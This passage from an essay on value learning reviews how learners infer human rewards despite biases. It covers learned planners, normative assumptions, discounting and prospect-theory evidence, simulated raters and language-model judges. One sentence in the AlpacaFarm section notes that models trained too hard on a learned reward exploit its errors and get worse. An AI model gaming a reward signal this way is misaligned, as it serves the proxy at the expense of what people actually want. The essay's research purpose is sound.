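The version with known rewards trained the network on 7,000 grids for which it had both the rewards and the agent's policy, then froze the network and inferred the rewards in 1,000 other grids. The version that assumed near-optimality had no known rewards. It first trained the network on 7,000 simulated optimal agents and used this network to make an initial guess at the real agent's rewards. Then it adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the agent's behaviour in 8,000 grids.

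As baselines, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate either an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent and didn't let it adapt. They also tried an exact planner that assumed near-optimal behaviour. The score was the true reward a machine earned by planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The averages below for each group of six agents are calculated from their results. The last column shows how often each learner predicted the optimal agent's move in grids with new walls but the same rewards.

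| Learner | Score, agents without noise | Score, noisy agents | Moves predicted, optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 61.3% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann | 74.6 | 84.8 | 59.8% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 86.6 | 92.5 | 62.0% |
| Learned planner, starts near optimal | 87.0 | 85.8 | 63.6% |
| Learned planner, neither assumption | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4% |
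| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal | 95.8 | 48.1 | 25.7% |

The learner with neither assumption was the best at predicting the optimal agent's moves, and the machine that used its rewards earned almost nothing. This is the failure that the theorem leads one to expect. If nothing ties the network to sensible planning, it can treat low rewards as attractive, or use some other code, and still predict well. (The results list the same score of 2.6 for all twelve agents, which is odd, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But a variant that adjusted the planner and the rewards in turn also failed with every agent.)

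The exact planner predicted the optimal agent's moves least accurately but led to the best result, 98.1 percent of the maximum reward. Several moves are often equally good in these grids, which makes the agent's choice hard to predict. The networks plausibly predicted better because they had learned how the simulated agents break ties, which would not improve the inferred rewards.

Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the planner is much smaller than the loss from planning approximately. They measured that loss on the optimal agent, where the two learned planners scored about 87 percent and exact planning scored 98.1 percent. The conclusion holds up well for the other agents without noise. Learning their planners gained almost nothing over assuming the agents were optimal, while the exact planner scored about nine points higher even though it had the wrong model for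 five of the six.

With the noisy agents, however, the learner with known rewards scored 92.5, far above the exact planner. With the noisy hyperbolic discounters it reached almost 99, compared with about 76 for the network that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Shah and colleagues didn't report an exact planner that allowed for the right amount of noise. Still, when an agent is both noisy and biased, knowing some of the rewards seems to help a great deal, and much more than assuming near-optimality.

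To infer what a real person wants in some tasks, the learner would first need data on what that person wanted in many others. Shah and colleagues also call it a strong assumption that someone has the same biases in every task, since people may use different rules of thumb for different problems. Assuming that people act near-optimally requires no such data, but that assumption is false for the daily smoker.

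Some later studies made the problem easier by restricting the planner again. Ghosal and colleagues also relied on known rewards, but used them to estimate only one number, $\beta$. Zhu and colleagues' learner had to infer only how forgetful an agent was. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that plans a little, acts, and then plans again, so it can fail by not planning far enough ahead. The learner can infer the agent's goal from a failed attempt. In all of these studies, the researchers decided beforehand what kinds of mistakes the agent could make, instead of trying to learn an arbitrary planner.

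### Which assumption to add

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the difficulty two years before the theorem, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought this problem was wide open, and very tough even when the person is making simple decisions in a toy universe.

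Like Shah, Christiano argues that a machine needs a model of people's mistakes to do better than they do, because that model determines which parts of their behaviour to discard. For a narrow task such as driving somewhere, it may be enough to assume that people are roughly rational and make simple random errors. This assumption is normative, and Christiano doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company, but doesn't offer a better one. Christiano suspects that cognitive scientists might eventually find that the question wasn't well defined, much as Infante and colleagues argue about Joe and the cake.

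De Font-Reaulx proposes inferring values from other values as well as from behaviour. This assumes that people value many things because they believe those things lead to others they care about. Someone who has never met a scorpion presumably doesn't want one in the bedroom, because they value their health. To use invented numbers again, if catching flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and she believes that a vaccine cuts her risk from 20 to 5 percent, then being vaccinated is worth 15 to her. Information about values can also reveal a mistake. If Ben hates anchovies but takes a can of them from a shelf, he probably meant to take something else.

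de Font-Reaulx designed this mainly to predict values that people never get the chance to show, and reports no experiment. It doesn't remove the sign-flipped pair. If flu were worth +100 to Miriam, the same calculation would make the vaccine worth −15, and a planner that always chose the worse option would still send her to get it. But once someone tells the learner that she doesn't want flu, the signs of the connected values follow. So the proposal can't replace a normative assumption, though it may make a single one go much further.

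Armstrong's approach starts from the observation that people recognise biases in each other. *Three anchorings* compares three cases in which one detail changes what someone will pay for chocolates. Almost everyone calls the effect a bias if the detail is a number the person has just read out, and a preference if it is the taste. Armstrong expects people to disagree if the detail is the seller's rudeness. The behaviour has the same form in each case, so any agreement must come from assumptions people share.

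*Anchoring vs Taste* (Armstrong, 2019) turns one such assumption into a toy human with two parts. A "modeller" picks out the facts that matter and asks an "assessor" for a price. The toy human watches a film and then offers £1 or £3 for a bar of chocolate. In one version of the film, a wheel lands on £0.01 or £100. The modeller doesn't mention the wheel, but the assessor has also seen the film and gives the higher price after the higher number. In the other version, the film reveals whether the bar contains nuts, and the modeller tells the assessor.

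The normative assumption is that anything the modeller leaves out is irrelevant to the agent's reward. This makes the wheel's effect a bias and the nuts' effect a likely preference. Armstrong then describes a second agent that offers the same prices, but whose modeller passes on the wheel's number and leaves out the nuts, so the same assumption now makes the nuts' effect a bias and the wheel's effect a likely preference.

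A learner that sees only prices can't distinguish these agents, so it has to examine their internal parts. An experimenter can then check whether it gives the two different verdicts. With a person, the learner would also have to find whatever in the brain corresponds to the modeller. Armstrong's example assumes that the parts are labelled correctly.

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) considers giving the learner a few labelled examples instead, such as "this case of anchoring is a bias". These might be enough for it to start making sense of psychology papers and other writing about people, and to learn the rest from them. Without the labels, that writing is just more behaviour to predict. This approach adds the assumptions that the labels are right and that biases have enough in common for a learner to generalise from a few of them. Armstrong worries about the second assumption,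 because anchoring may resemble a taste for nuts more than it resembles hindsight bias or racial bias.

In a comment on the essay, Sammy Martin suggests also comparing what people do with what they approve of. If a person has the same preferences in both cases, any difference must come from bias. This works well for the smoker who regrets every cigarette, but less well for a bias that affects actions and approval equally, because the comparison would show no difference and the learner would count the bias as a preference.

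An experimenter could test the labelling idea directly by building a toy human with several unrelated biases, labelling two of them for the learner and checking whether it recognises the others. The result would depend heavily on how similar the biases were, so a pass would mean little unless they differed from one another about as much as people's biases do.

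## How human biases differ from their toy versions

A typical toy human has a single bias, which keeps the same strength in every choice, follows one formula and counts as a mistake because the experimenter defines it as one. Psychological evidence suggests that real people differ in all four respects, and each difference can lead a learner tuned on toy humans to a wrong conclusion about a person.

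### Several biases in one choice

Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, asked 13,629 people in 61 countries to choose between sums of money now and later. They looked for five anomalies that someone with a constant discount rate would not show. Of the participants, 54 percent showed at least one anomaly and 33 percent showed more than one. All five concern delays, so the share of people with more than one bias of any kind is presumably higher.

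Two biases can partly cancel. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a course has a 50 percent chance of leading to a job next year that is worth 10. The person considering it is short-sighted and counts next year's rewards at half their value, but is also overconfident and thinks the chance is 90 percent. The job therefore adds $0.5\times0.9\times10=4.5$ to the appeal of the course, close to the 5 it would add for someone with neither bias. A learner that can measure this appeal from the person's choices infers the job's value from it.

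| Biases the learner allows for | Inferred value of the job |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Short-sightedness | 18 |
| Overconfidence | 5 |
| Both | 10 |

A learner tuned on a short-sighted toy human would do much worse here than one that ignored bias. If a machine could enrol the person in a harder course, with the same chance of the job but a cost of 7, the tuned learner would value the course at $0.5\times18-7=2$ and sign them up, although it is actually worth −2.

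A learner can also try to explain one bias with another. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. Most people would say the student underestimated the work, but a learner that only knows about hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

### A strength that changes with the question

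The hyperbolic agents described earlier have one constant, $k$, that sets how heavily they discount. Ruggeri and colleagues asked American participants to choose between \$500 now and \$550 in a year, and used comparable shares of local income in other countries. They then varied the later amount and repeated the questions with payments instead of gains, and with sums ten times as large.

With delays measured in years, the hyperbolic formula implies that someone takes \$500 now over \$550 in a year if $k$ is above 0.1. It implies the same choice between \$5,000 now and \$5,500 in a year, but 13.8 percent of participants were more patient with the larger sums. Some people's choices also depended on the wording. They would not wait a year for an extra \$50, but they also would not give up \$50 to get their money a year sooner, even though both questions offer the same options.

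The most common anomaly, at 40.1 percent, was discounting gains more than losses. Someone might take \$500 now over \$550 in a year, but also pay \$500 now to avoid paying \$550 in a year. Suppose a learner estimates $k=0.2$ from this person's choices about gains. It predicts that they will put off the payment, because \$550 in a year should feel like only \$458 now. When they pay at once, it infers that they dislike owing money and would pay at least \$42 to avoid it.

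If that person could borrow \$100 for a year without interest, the learner would count the repayment as \$83 and add \$42 for the unpleasantness of owing. The total of \$125 is more than the loan is worth, so a machine would turn it down. But if the person simply discounts losses less than gains, they would be glad to have the loan.

People also differ a lot in their biases. Ruggeri and colleagues scored impatience from 0 to 19, and national averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. But differences between countries explained at most 20 percent of the variation in scores, so a value-learning method could predict little about a person's patience from their country alone.

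The 46 percent of participants who showed no anomaly don't necessarily have a constant discount rate, since someone who always takes the money now will show few anomalies either way. The choices were also hypothetical, though Ruggeri and colleagues cite evidence that people choose similarly when the money is real.

Loss aversion also varies from one choice to another. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected online choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles and paid participants according to one of their choices. They fitted a model that could mix two ways of valuing payoffs, with a different mixture for each pair. In the fitted model, one way was loss-averse and the other treated gains and losses alike. The mixture depended mainly on the largest and smallest payoffs and on how widely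 the payoffs varied.

Suppose a learning algorithm models people as always counting losses double, and its data include someone accepting an even chance of winning 12 or losing 10. If the person wasn't loss-averse in that choice, they accepted because the bet is worth 1 on average. The algorithm still infers that winning 12 is worth at least 20 to them.

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel et al., 2019) reports that seeing the results of earlier choices strongly affects later ones, even when people have been told the exact odds. A toy human that knows the odds has nothing to learn from a run of bad luck. If a real person gives up a good bet after three losses, a learner tuned on that toy may infer that the person no longer wants the prize.

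### Stable patterns without a stable formula

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory (1979) is the best-known account of how people choose between risky options. In it, people value gains and losses differently and treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) repeated the original questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results held for 94 percent of the questions, and 12 of the 13 contrasts between questions replicated, although some effects were weaker than in 1979.

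This is good evidence that the patterns are real and that a toy model of a human should include them. But a planner needs a formula that assigns a number to every choice, and many formulas can produce the same patterns. For example, Chan and colleagues' prospect agent recodes gains and losses but uses the true probabilities.

Suppose someone pays 2 for a ticket with a 1 percent chance of a prize of 100, because a 1 percent chance feels to them like 5 percent. A learner that assumes Chan and colleagues' formula, with $c=2$, can't attribute the purchase to how likely the prize feels. Because the formula takes the logarithm of gains, the prize would have to be worth more than $10^{94}$ to justify the price. The learner could explain the purchase better by inferring that the person enjoys buying tickets, and a machine acting on that inference might buy them a lot of tickets.

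Peterson and colleagues used their data to test how much a better formula could improve predictions. They replaced parts of the classic formulas with neural networks and let each network learn whatever function predicted best. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which gamble most participants preferred, in pairs it had not been trained on.

| Model | What it allows | Correct |
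|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any valuation of payoffs, with true probabilities | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | Any valuation of payoffs and any distortion of probabilities | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | Two valuations and two distortions, mixed to suit each pair | 84.2% |
| Context-dependent | Any function of both gambles together | 84.8% |

In the first two models, the value of each gamble doesn't depend on the other gamble. Predictions improved most when Peterson and colleagues dropped that restriction, mainly because the value of a payoff could then depend on the other payoffs on offer. This makes value learning harder, because it usually assigns each outcome a single value that stays the same when the alternatives change.

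The gain from 82.3 to 84.8 percent removes about a seventh of prospect theory's errors. No model could have removed them all, because chance can decide which gamble gets the majority when a small group is almost evenly split. An average of only 16 people answered each problem, according to *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), which introduced the data.

Prospect theory had already done badly when Plonsky and colleagues compared models after a prediction contest, using part of the contest's data. On 48 problems held back from fitting, its average squared error was about twice that of BEAST, a model in which people respond mainly to average payoffs and to the chance of regretting their choice. One would have to observe about 15 other people facing the same choice to predict the next person's choice better than BEAST did, but only about 7 to do better than prospect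 theory. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because BEAST was also fitted to choices made after feedback and with unknown odds.

BEAST fell behind the best neural networks on Peterson and colleagues' much larger data set. But *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), the published version of Plonsky and colleagues' work, reports that combining machine learning with behavioural theory can still help even when data are plentiful and the theory alone predicts poorly.

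*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) looked for shorter descriptions of the same behaviour by searching for formulas that fit the large data set. The best one it found values payoffs and probabilities much as prospect theory does, but then counts only each gamble's advantage over the other.

People may also switch between simple rules. In *How Many Mechanisms?*, Seror (2026) examined three sets of lottery choices. For most people, a few rules organised the choices better than one would expect if they followed a standard utility model. One rule is to look only at each lottery's most likely payoff.

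Someone using that rule would choose a 60 percent chance of 10 and otherwise nothing over a 60 percent chance of 8 and otherwise 7, because 10 is more than 8. The lottery they choose is worth 6 on average, and the one they reject is worth 7.6. A learner that fits a utility function would infer that this person likes risk, and might put their savings into something volatile.

These results also depend on who takes part. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) compared Peterson and colleagues' online participants with people in a laboratory. In some pairs, one gamble is plainly better because it is at least as likely as the other to pay any given sum or more. In the laboratory, usually between 84 and 100 percent of people chose the better gamble. Online, between 62 and 97 percent did.

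Thomas and colleagues adjusted a network trained on the laboratory data by assuming that 27.6 percent of the online participants were guessing and that the rest chose with extra noise. On the online data, this closed more than half of the accuracy gap between that network and one trained on the online data. So some of what looks like human irrationality in the larger online data set is probably inattention.

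A Boltzmann learner would wrongly infer weak preferences from this inattention. If attentive people choose an option 95 percent of the time and 27.6 percent of participants guess, participants overall choose it 83 percent of the time. With $\beta=1$, the learner infers a value gap of 1.6, but the gap for attentive people is 2.9.

### Mistakes that save effort

Suppose a kettle costs \$23 in the nearest shop and \$20 across town, and the trip would take \$5 worth of time and trouble. Someone who buys the nearer kettle without checking other prices hasn't made a mistake worth correcting. A toy human with a short planning horizon would buy the same kettle, but the experimenter would have labeled the short horizon a bias. A machine that corrected this bias by sending the person across town would leave them \$2 worse off.

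When buying a car with \$3,000 at stake, the person visits three dealers, while the toy human buys from the first because its planning horizon never changes. A learner tuned on the toy human would have to attribute the person's extra visits to a reward, such as enjoying showrooms.

Resource rationality is the idea that people maximise expected utility as well as they can, given the time and effort thinking takes and the limits of their minds. Ho and Griffiths present it as a way to make a theory of human choice both accurate and general. Classical rationality applies to any situation but is false as a description of how people choose. Psychologists' long list of heuristics and biases is more accurate in the situations they studied, but it's hard to know which heuristic someone will use in a new one. If biases come from saving time and effort on thinking, a modeller could work out which shortcut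 makes sense in each situation.

This suggests a different kind of toy human, one that finds thinking effortful and decides how much of it to do. Zhu and colleagues' forgetful agents, which learned to allow for their forgetting by looking at an object again, are close to this. The answer key for such a toy human would still contain a reward function, but a choice that saved more effort than it lost in reward would no longer count as an error.

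Explaining biases by the cost of thinking risks explaining too much, because nobody can observe that cost directly. A person who never compares prices may find comparing them tiring or may not care about money. A learner that can assume any cost therefore has another way to fit the same behaviour with the wrong values. The account also fits the kettle example better than the daily smoker, who has probably thought about smoking a great deal.

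Whether a choice reflects a person's values or a mistake can also depend on external circumstances. Ruggeri and colleagues found a much stronger preference for immediate gains in countries with extreme inflation, and they call this preference rational in a bad financial environment. If prices rise by 50 percent in a year, \$550 next year buys what \$367 buys today. A learner tuned on short-sighted toy humans would treat someone who chose \$500 now over \$550 in a year as biased. If it chose the \$550 on their behalf, they would lose more than a quarter of what the \$500 could have bought.

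### What a learner would face in a real brain

In the second half of the 2017 post, orthonormal writes that a value learner general enough to cope with a human brain would have to infer how a person's heuristics rate outcomes, and that even this would probably not be sufficient.

It can be hard to tell whether the ratings apply to states of the world or to actions taken in those states. Suppose someone who lives alone cooks dinner every evening. They may value having dinner on the table, in which case a machine could cook it for them. But if they value the cooking, the machine would take away the part they liked. Their behaviour fits both descriptions as long as they cook every dinner themselves. Many grid worlds used to test value learning attach rewards only to squares, so a learner can pass those tests without dealing with this problem.

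The ratings may also leave out important information the person has seen. Someone who judges loans by the monthly payment may choose \$500 a month for five years over \$600 a month for four, and pay \$1,200 more in total. If the learner assumes they considered the total, it will infer that they badly need to keep their monthly spending low.

Finally, people don't always do what they rate highest. The post expects actions and ratings to agree closely in some conditions, but it doesn't say which conditions those are. It concludes that all this is far beyond what cooperative inverse reinforcement learning could infer. (In that framework, a person and a machine work together towards a reward that only the person knows.)

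The post still gives some reason for hope. It assumes that the path from observation to action divides roughly into separate parts, that one of these parts rates outcomes, and that the others have been at least somewhat selected for performance.

Both assumptions would help with the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. If people do act on ratings of outcomes, a learner can reject the explanation that the smoker wants nothing and simply smokes. If selection has removed the most harmful ways of choosing, large, pointless errors become less likely, and the effort-saving shortcuts that resource rationality describes become more likely.

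But selection can't rule out the sign-flipped explanation, because a brain that worked that way would perform just as well. And even if evolution favoured a strong taste for sugar because it helped people survive, that doesn't settle whether someone on a diet values the donut.

### When a failure on a simple agent counts

The usual argument for rejecting a method that failed on a toy human is that failure on an easy case is reason enough, even though all these differences may make the rejection seem unfair.

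This defence works best when people share the feature that caused the failure. Suppose a learner assumes a constant discount rate and misreads every agent whose preferences reverse over time. Ruggeri and colleagues found such reversals in all 61 countries they studied. Making the agent more realistic, by letting its discounting vary with the stakes and the wording, would add to what the learner must model without removing the original problem.

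A more realistic agent can still be easier for a particular learner. In the example of the course, the learner that ignores bias would estimate the job's value at 5 if the person were only short-sighted and at 18 if they were only overconfident. Both estimates are far off, but its estimate for the person with both biases is 9, which is fairly accurate. That accuracy depends on how strong the two biases are. If the person counted next year's rewards at 70 percent of their value instead of half, the estimate would be 12.6. Failures on simple agents show that the method is unreliable, but they don't show how large its errors will be for a given person.

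A method can also fail only because the toy human leaves out evidence that people would provide. For example, a learner might detect biases by asking the same question in two ways and checking whether the answer changes. It could learn something from a person who won't wait a year for \$50 and won't pay \$50 to avoid the wait. It would learn nothing from a toy human that receives only payoffs and delays, because the toy human would receive the same input for both questions.

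Other failures depend on a feature of the toy agent that people rarely have. A learner may fail on orthonormal's voting agent because the agent chooses in strict cycles. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' proof that a learner may never recover the rewards relies on an agent that never tries a second film.

The experimenter's labels can also be wrong. Suppose a person chooses the nearer kettle and the experimenter labels the choice an oversight. A learner that infers that the person values saving time will be scored as wrong, even though it may be right.

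An experimenter who suspects that a result is an artefact of the toy model can change the suspect feature and rerun the test. For the learner that compares wordings, this means giving the toy human a rule for responding to wording. For a learner that fails on a hyperbolic agent, it might mean letting $k$ vary from choice to choice and adding a second bias. If a small change makes the failure disappear, the failure was probably due to the toy model. If it persists across the strengths and combinations of biases that people show, it's fair to count it as a failure of the method.

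## Simulated raters and language models in place of hand-written agents

Most toy humans act in a small world while a learner watches. Developers who train language models from human feedback instead collect comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same request and says which is better. To test a method that learns from such comparisons, an experimenter can replace the person with a simulated rater, a program that has a known reward function and compares options by an imperfect rule. The learner fits a reward function to the comparisons, a machine trains on the fitted function, and the experimenter measures how much of the true reward the machine earns.

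### Building errors into a rater

In *B-Pref*, the rater compares short clips of a simulated robot walking or handling objects. A perfect rater adds up the true reward in each clip and picks the clip with the higher total. The other raters each depart from this in one way. One follows the Boltzmann rule with $\beta=1$, and another gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. A third is short-sighted, a fourth skips a pair if neither clip earns enough reward, and a fifth declares a tie if the totals are close.

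Boltzmann noise and random mistakes affect a learner differently. If one clip is worth 10 more than the other, the Boltzmann rater picks the worse clip about once in 22,000 comparisons, while the mistaken rater picks it once in ten comparisons, however large the gap. From nine right answers in ten, a learner that assumes Boltzmann choice with $\beta=1$ infers a gap of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, even if the true gap is 30.

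The short-sighted rater multiplies the reward at step $t$ of an $H$-step clip by $\gamma^{H-t}$, with $\gamma=0.9$, so it judges a clip mostly by its last steps. Suppose, for illustration, that clips have 50 steps and the robot earns 1 for each step it walks. In one clip it walks for 30 steps and then falls over, and in another it lies still for 30 steps and then walks for 20. The true totals are 30 and 20, but the rater counts them as 1.2 and 8.8. The short-sighted planners described earlier have the opposite fault, since they neglect later rewards.

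The two learning algorithms in the benchmark did fairly well with raters that never gave a wrong answer, but often did poorly with noisy or mistaken ones. On a harder task with a four-legged robot, raters that skipped pairs or declared ties were more useful than the perfect rater. This may be because a perfect rater always picks the better of two nearly equal clips, which leads a Boltzmann learner to overestimate the difference between them.

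A later paper, *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026), uses simulated raters whose chance of a mistake depends on what they are comparing. For example, a rater might err more often when two clips look alike, or when the robot's joints exert much more force in one clip than in the other.

Suppose 20 percent of the labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, the labels still favor the right answer 80 percent of the time for every kind of pair. If the errors all fall on one quarter of the pairs, the labels favor the wrong answer 80 percent of the time there, and the learner has no obvious way to distinguish these errors from a real preference.

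Li and colleagues tested *RIME* (2024), a method that filters out labels that look wrong, on patterned errors. In some settings it learned much less well than with uniform errors, and in most settings algorithms with no filter could do better. But with a simulated walking robot, RIME performed better with force-related errors than with uniform ones.

Real ratings seem to contain patterned errors too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two sets of human feedback and found that the raters' inconsistency was systematic and leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. There is no answer key, so we can't tell from this change whether the new verdicts are closer to what people value. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that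 some answers express no preference, so a learner has nothing to recover from them.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) simulates groups of experts who share a known ranking but have a $\beta$ of 1, 0 or −1. Those with a $\beta$ of −1 tend to prefer the worse option. The sign-flipped explanation from Armstrong and Mindermann's work applies here too, because a learner's predictions stay the same if it reverses both the reward function and the sign of every expert's $\beta$. With one reliable expert and three adversarial ones, a learner that assumed most experts were reliable would get the ranking backwards.

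### One noise number for each type of feedback

Ghosal and colleagues used feedback on known rewards to estimate a separate $\beta$ for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which the person halts a robot partway through a task. For each type of feedback, they gave the simulated person four known reward functions and collected five pieces of feedback on each. The learner then inferred an unknown reward function from five more pieces of feedback.

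A small example shows why the fitted $\beta$ helped with short-sighted demonstrators but not with optimistic ones. Two agents can each accept or refuse a bet that is equally likely to win or lose and is settled one step later. Both are Boltzmann-rational with $\beta=1$ apart from their bias. The short-sighted agent counts later payoffs at half their value, and the optimistic agent has $\omega=0.2$, like the climber.

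| Bet | True value | Short-sighted agent accepts | Optimistic agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 4 or lose 2 | 1 | 62% | 93% |
| Win 2 or lose 4 | −1 | 38% | 65% |

The short-sighted agent behaves exactly like an unbiased agent with $\beta=0.5$, so a learner that estimates $\beta$ from the first bet can use it on the second and correctly infer that the second bet is worth −1. The optimistic agent looks like an unbiased agent with $\beta=2.6$ on the first bet. If the learner uses this estimate on the second bet, it infers a value of 0.23, and a machine relying on that value would accept the bet on the agent's behalf. No positive $\beta$ fits the second bet, because optimism has changed which option looks better to the agent.

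Fitting a single noise parameter, $\beta$, can compensate for a bias that shrinks all differences in value by about the same factor, but not for one whose effect depends on the rewards. Consistent with this, Ghosal and colleagues found that across many reward functions, the best-fitting $\beta$ barely changed for short-sighted agents but varied much more for optimistic ones. Fitting $\beta$ also helped with the peak-seeking (extremal) agent, perhaps partly because that agent behaves like a short-sighted one at its mildest setting, but they didn't analyse it in the same way.

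Short-sightedness fits this description only when the payoffs arrive at similar times. The short-sighted agent chose the donut shop next door over the better café 88 percent of the time, which no positive $\beta$ can produce. Calibration on known rewards would give $\beta=0$. The learner would then ignore the agent's choices, so it would learn nothing about the agent's values but wouldn't be misled.

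This caution is probably a large part of the benefit. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating $\beta$ does much more harm than underestimating it, and they prove part of the reason. If a person chooses perfectly, the true reward function is among the best-fitting ones at any $\beta$. But if the person picks an option worth 2 less than the best, the true reward function gives that choice a probability of at most 14 percent at $\beta=1$, and less than 0.005 percent at $\beta=5$. A learner that overestimates $\beta$ will therefore almost rule out the true reward function after one mistake.

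They also ran a study with seven people, who gave demonstrations and comparisons for reward functions the researchers assigned. The controls were slippery, which made demonstrations hard. Fitting $\beta$ improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations and made little difference for comparisons, where people were nearly optimal. Fitting $\beta$ helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. Seven people is a very small sample, and the calibration assumes that someone can pursue an assigned reward function as they would their own.

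### One number for each feature

Someone can also be careful about one part of a task and careless about another. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. Their model has a separate $\beta$ for each feature of the task. Behaviour depends only on each feature's $\beta$ multiplied by its weight in the reward function, so the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it.

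Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, says which ones it is unsure about and asks the person to demonstrate again. In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot asks for comparisons instead. In simulations with few questions, using the demonstrations to choose questions did up to 30.8 percent better than the standard approach. However, when the robot explained what it was unsure about, the simulated person attended to exactly those features. Real people are unlikely to follow the explanations so precisely, although the explanations also helped in a user study.

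### One number for each answer

Horter and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, lower $\beta$ when a language model acting as a judge suspects a bias. If $D$ is the judge's estimated probability of bias, the method sets

$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the level of suspicion at which $\beta$ falls to one half, and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. The judge scores the response the rater chose, so a rater who avoids the trap in a tricky question still counts almost fully.

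They tested this on two sets of questions inspired by psychologists' findings on bias. One well-known question describes Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, which can't be more likely than the first. For each question, they paired a correct answer with a biased one and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four.

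No fixed $\beta$ can correct for such raters. If the biased answer wins three-quarters of the comparisons, a Boltzmann learner gives it the higher reward, and changing $\beta$ only changes the size of the gap between the two rewards. If $\beta$ varies by answer, the correct answer gets the higher reward when its $\beta$ is more than three times that of the biased answer.

The larger data set covers 29 biases. The table shows how often a language model answered correctly after training. Before training, it answered correctly 42.4 percent of the time.

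| Share of labels favouring the biased answer | Trained with $\beta=1$ | Trained with varying $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3/4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5/6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

On the smaller data set, the method again did far better than any fixed $\beta$. It beat the untrained model by 8.3 points, but with only 21 test questions the difference was not statistically significant.

These are large effects, but most of the information about what is biased comes from the judge. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85 percent accuracy, the method improved on a fixed $\beta$ by over 80 points. For the four where its accuracy was below 55 percent, the improvement was at most 1 point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge was systematically wrong and reverse its scores. They report that the weights would still help more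 than they harmed if the judge were only slightly better than chance. They calculated this from the weights and didn't train new models to test it.

The formula also can't serve as the planner for a toy human, because it weights evidence rather than describing how a rater chooses. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.9 for the correct answer and 0.1 for the biased one, and the correct answer's reward is 2 higher, the two choices get probabilities of 86 and 45 percent, which add up to more than 100.

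Another limit is that questions like the one about Linda have a right answer regardless of anyone's values. If a seller's rudeness changes what someone will pay for chocolates, a language model acting as judge would have to classify the change as a bias or a preference, and the normative assumption would be hidden in that classification. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but argue that they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have long documented irrationality.

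### Language models as raters

A language model can also take the rater's place. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used language models to compare answers to everyday requests. A thousand comparisons cost \$6, about a fiftieth of what human raters would have cost. GPT-4, given a single prompt, agreed with human raters 65 percent of the time, about as often as human raters agreed with each other (66 percent).

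Although this rater matched how often people agree, it was still a poor substitute for them because it was too consistent. When developers train a model too hard on a learned reward, the model can exploit errors in that reward, and its answers get worse. Training with human feedback showed this effect, but GPT-4's feedback alone didn't reproduce it well. Dubois and colleagues therefore used 13 simulated raters, with different models and prompts, and reversed a random 25 percent of their judgments.

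They judged their simulator by how closely its ranking of training methods matched the ranking from human feedback. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 without the models they hadn't trained themselves. This agreement is useful to a developer choosing a method, but it doesn't show that any method recovered what people value, because neither the human nor the simulated raters had a known reward function.

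### Simulators trained on human choices

Off-the-shelf language models may also be the wrong starting point for a simulated person. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that language models overestimate how rational people are (*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*). If such a model played the human, the test would be too easy for a learner that assumes people choose almost rationally.

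One remedy is to train the language model on what people did. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), by Binz, Akata and colleagues, introduced Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 with further training on psychology experiments written out in words. The data cover more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), Centaur matched human behaviour better than Llama and existing cognitive models did, including on some tasks that were not in its training data. Centaur can attempt any experiment described in words, whereas the risky-choice studies discussed earlier needed a separate model for each kind of problem.

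*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Centaur's average log loss was 0.51 on one task, in which people make two choices in a row and can either plan ahead or repeat whatever was rewarded last time. Guessing between two options would score 0.69. Centaur therefore gave the choices people made a geometric average probability of about 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

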